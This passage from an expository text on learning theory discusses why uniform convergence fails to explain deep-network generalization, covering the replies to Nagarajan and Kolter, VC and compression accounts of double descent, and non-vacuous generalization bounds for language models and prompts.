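One response to the random-label experiments is to discard all the functions that training never selects on real data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, prune the class as far as possible by keeping only the functions that the algorithm learns from a set of typical samples with total probability at least 1 − δ. In their examples, D is still close to 1 over this pruned class, although every function in it has a very small population error.

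Their simplest example is a linear classifier with labels y = ±1. Each input has a signal part 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and a noise part z. The noise has k independent normal coordinates of variance 32/k, so its squared length is about 32. One pass of gradient descent from zero gives the weights 2nu for the signal and Σ yᵢzᵢ for the noise.

On a new input, the signal contributes 4y to the output. The noise contributes 0 on average, with standard deviation 32√(n/k). If k = 1,000n, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier errs on fewer than one new input in 10,000. On a training input, the noise matches its own copy in the weights and contributes 32y, so the output is about 36y. But if we reverse the sign of that input's noise, the output becomes 4y − 32y = −28y, which has the wrong sign.

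Reversing the noise in the whole sample therefore produces a data set on which the classifier is always wrong. The normal distribution is symmetric, so this data set is as likely as the original. We cannot exclude all the reversed samples as untypical without excluding the originals too. Some typical sample therefore has a typical reversal, and the function learned from the sample has empirical error 1 on its reversal.

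The VC entropy of the pruned class is also close to its maximum. For any subset of the sample, reversing the noise of those inputs only and training on the result gives a classifier that is wrong on exactly that subset of the original sample. There are 2ⁿ subsets, and nearly all of them lead to typical training sets, so the class has nearly 2ⁿ error patterns.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. They placed two classes on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on 4,000 to 65,000 examples. Test error fell roughly like 1/√n. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives a sample with the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in the new sample. They conjecture that gradient descent generally finds boundaries that are simple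 on a large scale but have small irregularities near the training points.

Some earlier bounds use the size of the weights instead of their number. In an experiment with a five-layer network trained on handwritten digits in batches of one example, these bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68, where n is the number of training examples, while the test error fell like n^(−0.43). The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values as the training set grew.

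### Replies to the example

Bartlett and Long (2020) point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that uniform convergence fails here in the harmless direction. The functions in the example have higher error on some samples than in the population, as the finite sets do when every correct label is 0. One-sided uniform convergence holds for the pruned class, because all its functions have small population error.

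Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result covers only two-sided convergence, but reply that existing techniques are two-sided and that even bounds usually stated in one direction are nearly vacuous in their examples. Relying on one-sided convergence also risks circularity, because we know the pruned class satisfies it from already knowing that its functions predict well, which is what a bound is supposed to establish.

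Negrea and colleagues keep two-sided convergence but apply it to a different function. They compare the learned classifier with a surrogate that depends less on the sample, and split the gap between population and empirical error into three parts:

- the difference between the two functions' population errors;
- the surrogate's own gap;
- the difference between their empirical errors.

Uniform convergence then only needs to cover the surrogates.

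Their example has inputs of 2d random bits. The learned rule is wrong on exactly those inputs that are missing from the sample but whose opposites, with every bit flipped, are in it. Its population error is at most n/2^(2d), but it is wrong on nearly all of the flipped sample, so D is close to 1. They build the surrogate by redrawing the first k bits of each training input, relabelling, retraining, and averaging over all possible redraws. A redrawn sample is as likely as the original, so the average population error does not change, but the error on the flipped sample falls from nearly 1 to about 2⁻ᵏ. With n = 1,000 and 100 bits per input, redrawing 20 bits of each input lowers their bound on the average gap to about 0.014.

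For linear regression with more coordinates than examples, Negrea and colleagues use as their surrogate the fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. They later corrected this result, which needs a slightly stronger condition than they first stated. These examples show that uniform convergence can be part of an explanation even when it fails for the learned functions. But constructing these surrogates requires knowing how the data arise, and they do not construct one for a realistic network.

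Bartlett and Long also prove a limitation of generalisation bounds that does not depend on two-sided convergence. They consider linear regression with noisy labels, where the learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits every example exactly. Suppose a bound on its excess error depends only on the learned function, the sample size n and the confidence level, holds for a broad set of distributions, and does not get much worse with slightly more data. Then for some distributions the excess error is at most a constant times 1/√n, but for most n the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

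The proof compares two situations that produce the same learned functions. In one, inputs never repeat, so fitting the noise at the training points does almost no harm. In the other, all inputs come from a fixed list only a constant factor longer than the sample, so many future inputs will be points that occurred once in training, where the learner repeats a noisy label. A bound that depends only on the learned function must be large to be valid in the second situation, so it must be just as large in the first. The argument does not apply to bounds that use other information about the distribution.

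None of this contradicts the equivalence between uniform convergence and learnability over all distributions. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning in that sense and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalises on a particular distribution.

### Double descent

In many experiments, test error falls, rises and then falls again as the number of weights increases. The peak comes near the smallest size at which the model can fit the training data. This pattern, called double descent, conflicts with the usual advice based on the VC dimension, which is to choose a class that is neither too small nor too rich. Many researchers regard it as evidence against VC theory.

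Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, argue that VC bounds explain it fully. They study linear classifiers on m random features, for which they use

h ≤ min(|w|², m) + 1,

where h is the VC dimension and |w| the length of the weight vector. For small m, h grows with the number of features. Once the model fits the data exactly, training picks the shortest weight vector that does so, and this vector becomes shorter as m grows. Hence h falls again. At zero training error, their bound on the test error is

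(3h/n)(ln(n/h) + 1).

This is of order h/n instead of √(h/n), the same improvement as in the last column of the table of examples per weight. Lee and Cherkassky tested the formula on 800 images of the handwritten digits 5 and 8. For least squares, the test error peaked near 800 features, and the bound rose and fell with it.

The agreement in shape is striking, but the formula does not give a guarantee. Lee and Cherkassky replaced the worst-case constants with smaller ones that they consider suitable for real data. For h = 10 and n = 800, this lowers the bound from about 0.32 to 0.20. The formula for h also requires a margin, since multiplying w by a constant changes its length but none of the labels it assigns. This makes h a fat-shattering dimension, and its formula assumes that all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin. Lee and Cherkassky rescale each feature to lie between −1 and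 1 to meet this assumption, but a point with m such features can be up to √m from the origin.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, also argues that old tools can explain double descent, but that the VC dimension cannot. Wilson argues that larger models have many more weight settings that fit the data, and that the simple ones among them take up a growing share of the space, so training finds them more easily. A setting is simple if small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, so the weights can be described in few bits. Wilson reproduces double descent with a linear model and traces it back to at least 1989.

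Morris and colleagues use their measurements of capacity to locate the peak. On random sequences, test loss was highest when the training set held roughly as much information as the model could store. They suggest that a model with no room left to memorise examples separately has to use patterns that the examples share.

### Counting the bits of the trained network

Wilson's main argument is that a bound should depend on the function that training selects, not on everything the class could have fitted. Before seeing the data, give each function f in a countable class a prior probability P(f), with a total of at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality with failure probability δP(f) for each function gives, with probability at least 1 − δ for all f at once,

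R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

For M functions with equal priors, ln(1/P(f)) is ln M, as in the union bound. We can instead give functions with shorter descriptions a higher prior. If a fixed code describes f in C bits, ln(1/P(f)) is then about C ln 2, which replaces H(n).

The resulting bound distinguishes real labels from random ones. Fewer than 2^49,990 functions have descriptions shorter than 49,990 bits, so the chance that any of them fits 50,000 coin-flip labels is below one in a thousand. A network that fits such labels therefore almost certainly needs a longer description, and the bound on its gap is at least 0.59. For real labels, Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who bounded the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6% with 95% confidence. In the simple formula above, a gap of that size corresponds to a description of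 only about 4,000 bits.

These guarantees avoid Nagarajan and Kolter's example because they apply to the compressed network, and compression probably removes the noise that a network picks up from its training sample. In their linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with a good bound, but the bound does not carry over to the original classifier. Wilson considers it an open question why training leads to networks that compress so well.

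### Guarantees for language models

Language models add two difficulties, because their log loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a text depend on one another. Mixing a small amount of the uniform distribution into every prediction limits the loss. Finzi and colleagues describe two approaches to the dependence that Lotfi and colleagues tried in 2024. The first treats whole documents as the independent examples. Modern models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, so this approach requires compressing the model by a factor of more than 100, which badly damages it.

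The second approach works with individual tokens. Fix a model in advance and compare its loss on each token with its expected loss given all the earlier tokens. The difference has mean zero given the past, however strongly the tokens depend on one another. Sums of such differences concentrate almost like sums of independent terms, by a result called Azuma's inequality. With T tokens and a loss range of Δ, the gap is then at most about

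Δ√(ln(1/P(f))/(2T)).

Finzi and colleagues improve on this with an inequality that uses the observed variation in the loss. If a model has W weights stored in b bits each, their measure of complexity is

𝒞 = (W/T) b ln 2,

plus a negligible term. This is the limit on entropy per example from before, with b bits instead of 16. For 20 tokens per weight and b = 3, it is about 0.10 instead of 0.55. Their bound on the gap is

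𝒞 ln V + Σ√𝒞 + √(2𝒞) + the loss added by rounding the weights,

where V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ measures the variation in the loss. The largest term is proportional to 𝒞, whereas Azuma's inequality gives a term proportional to its square root.

In their worked example with a 50,000-token vocabulary, the terms add up to about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. A loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens instead of 50,000. As models grow at a fixed ratio of tokens to weights, 𝒞 stays the same for a given b, but the variation and the rounding loss decrease, so the bound improves.

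The guarantee covers the expected loss when the next token is redrawn after each context in the training text, but not the loss on new documents, whose contexts were not in that text.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the number of weights with the number of features active inside the model, drawn from a dictionary of 16,000 to 25,000. With 200,000 calibration examples, it bounds the loss at 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small (guessing gives 15.62) and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B (guessing gives 17.97). Both bounds are non-vacuous but loose, since the measured losses are 7.37 and 6.43 bits. With 32,000 examples, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing. The worked example from Finzi and colleagues corresponds to about 5.5 bits, so their guarantee is by far the strongest of these, though its scope is narrower.

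Other work bounds generalization after pretraining. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concerns models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) keeps the weights fixed and counts the possible prompts. There are V^k prompts of k tokens, so with equal priors a 100-token prompt has a negative log prior of about 1,080 nats, and the bound on the generalization gap for 1,000 examples is 0.74. If a prior that favours ordinary text assigns the same prompt 2 nats per token, the total is 200 nats and the bound falls to about 0.32.
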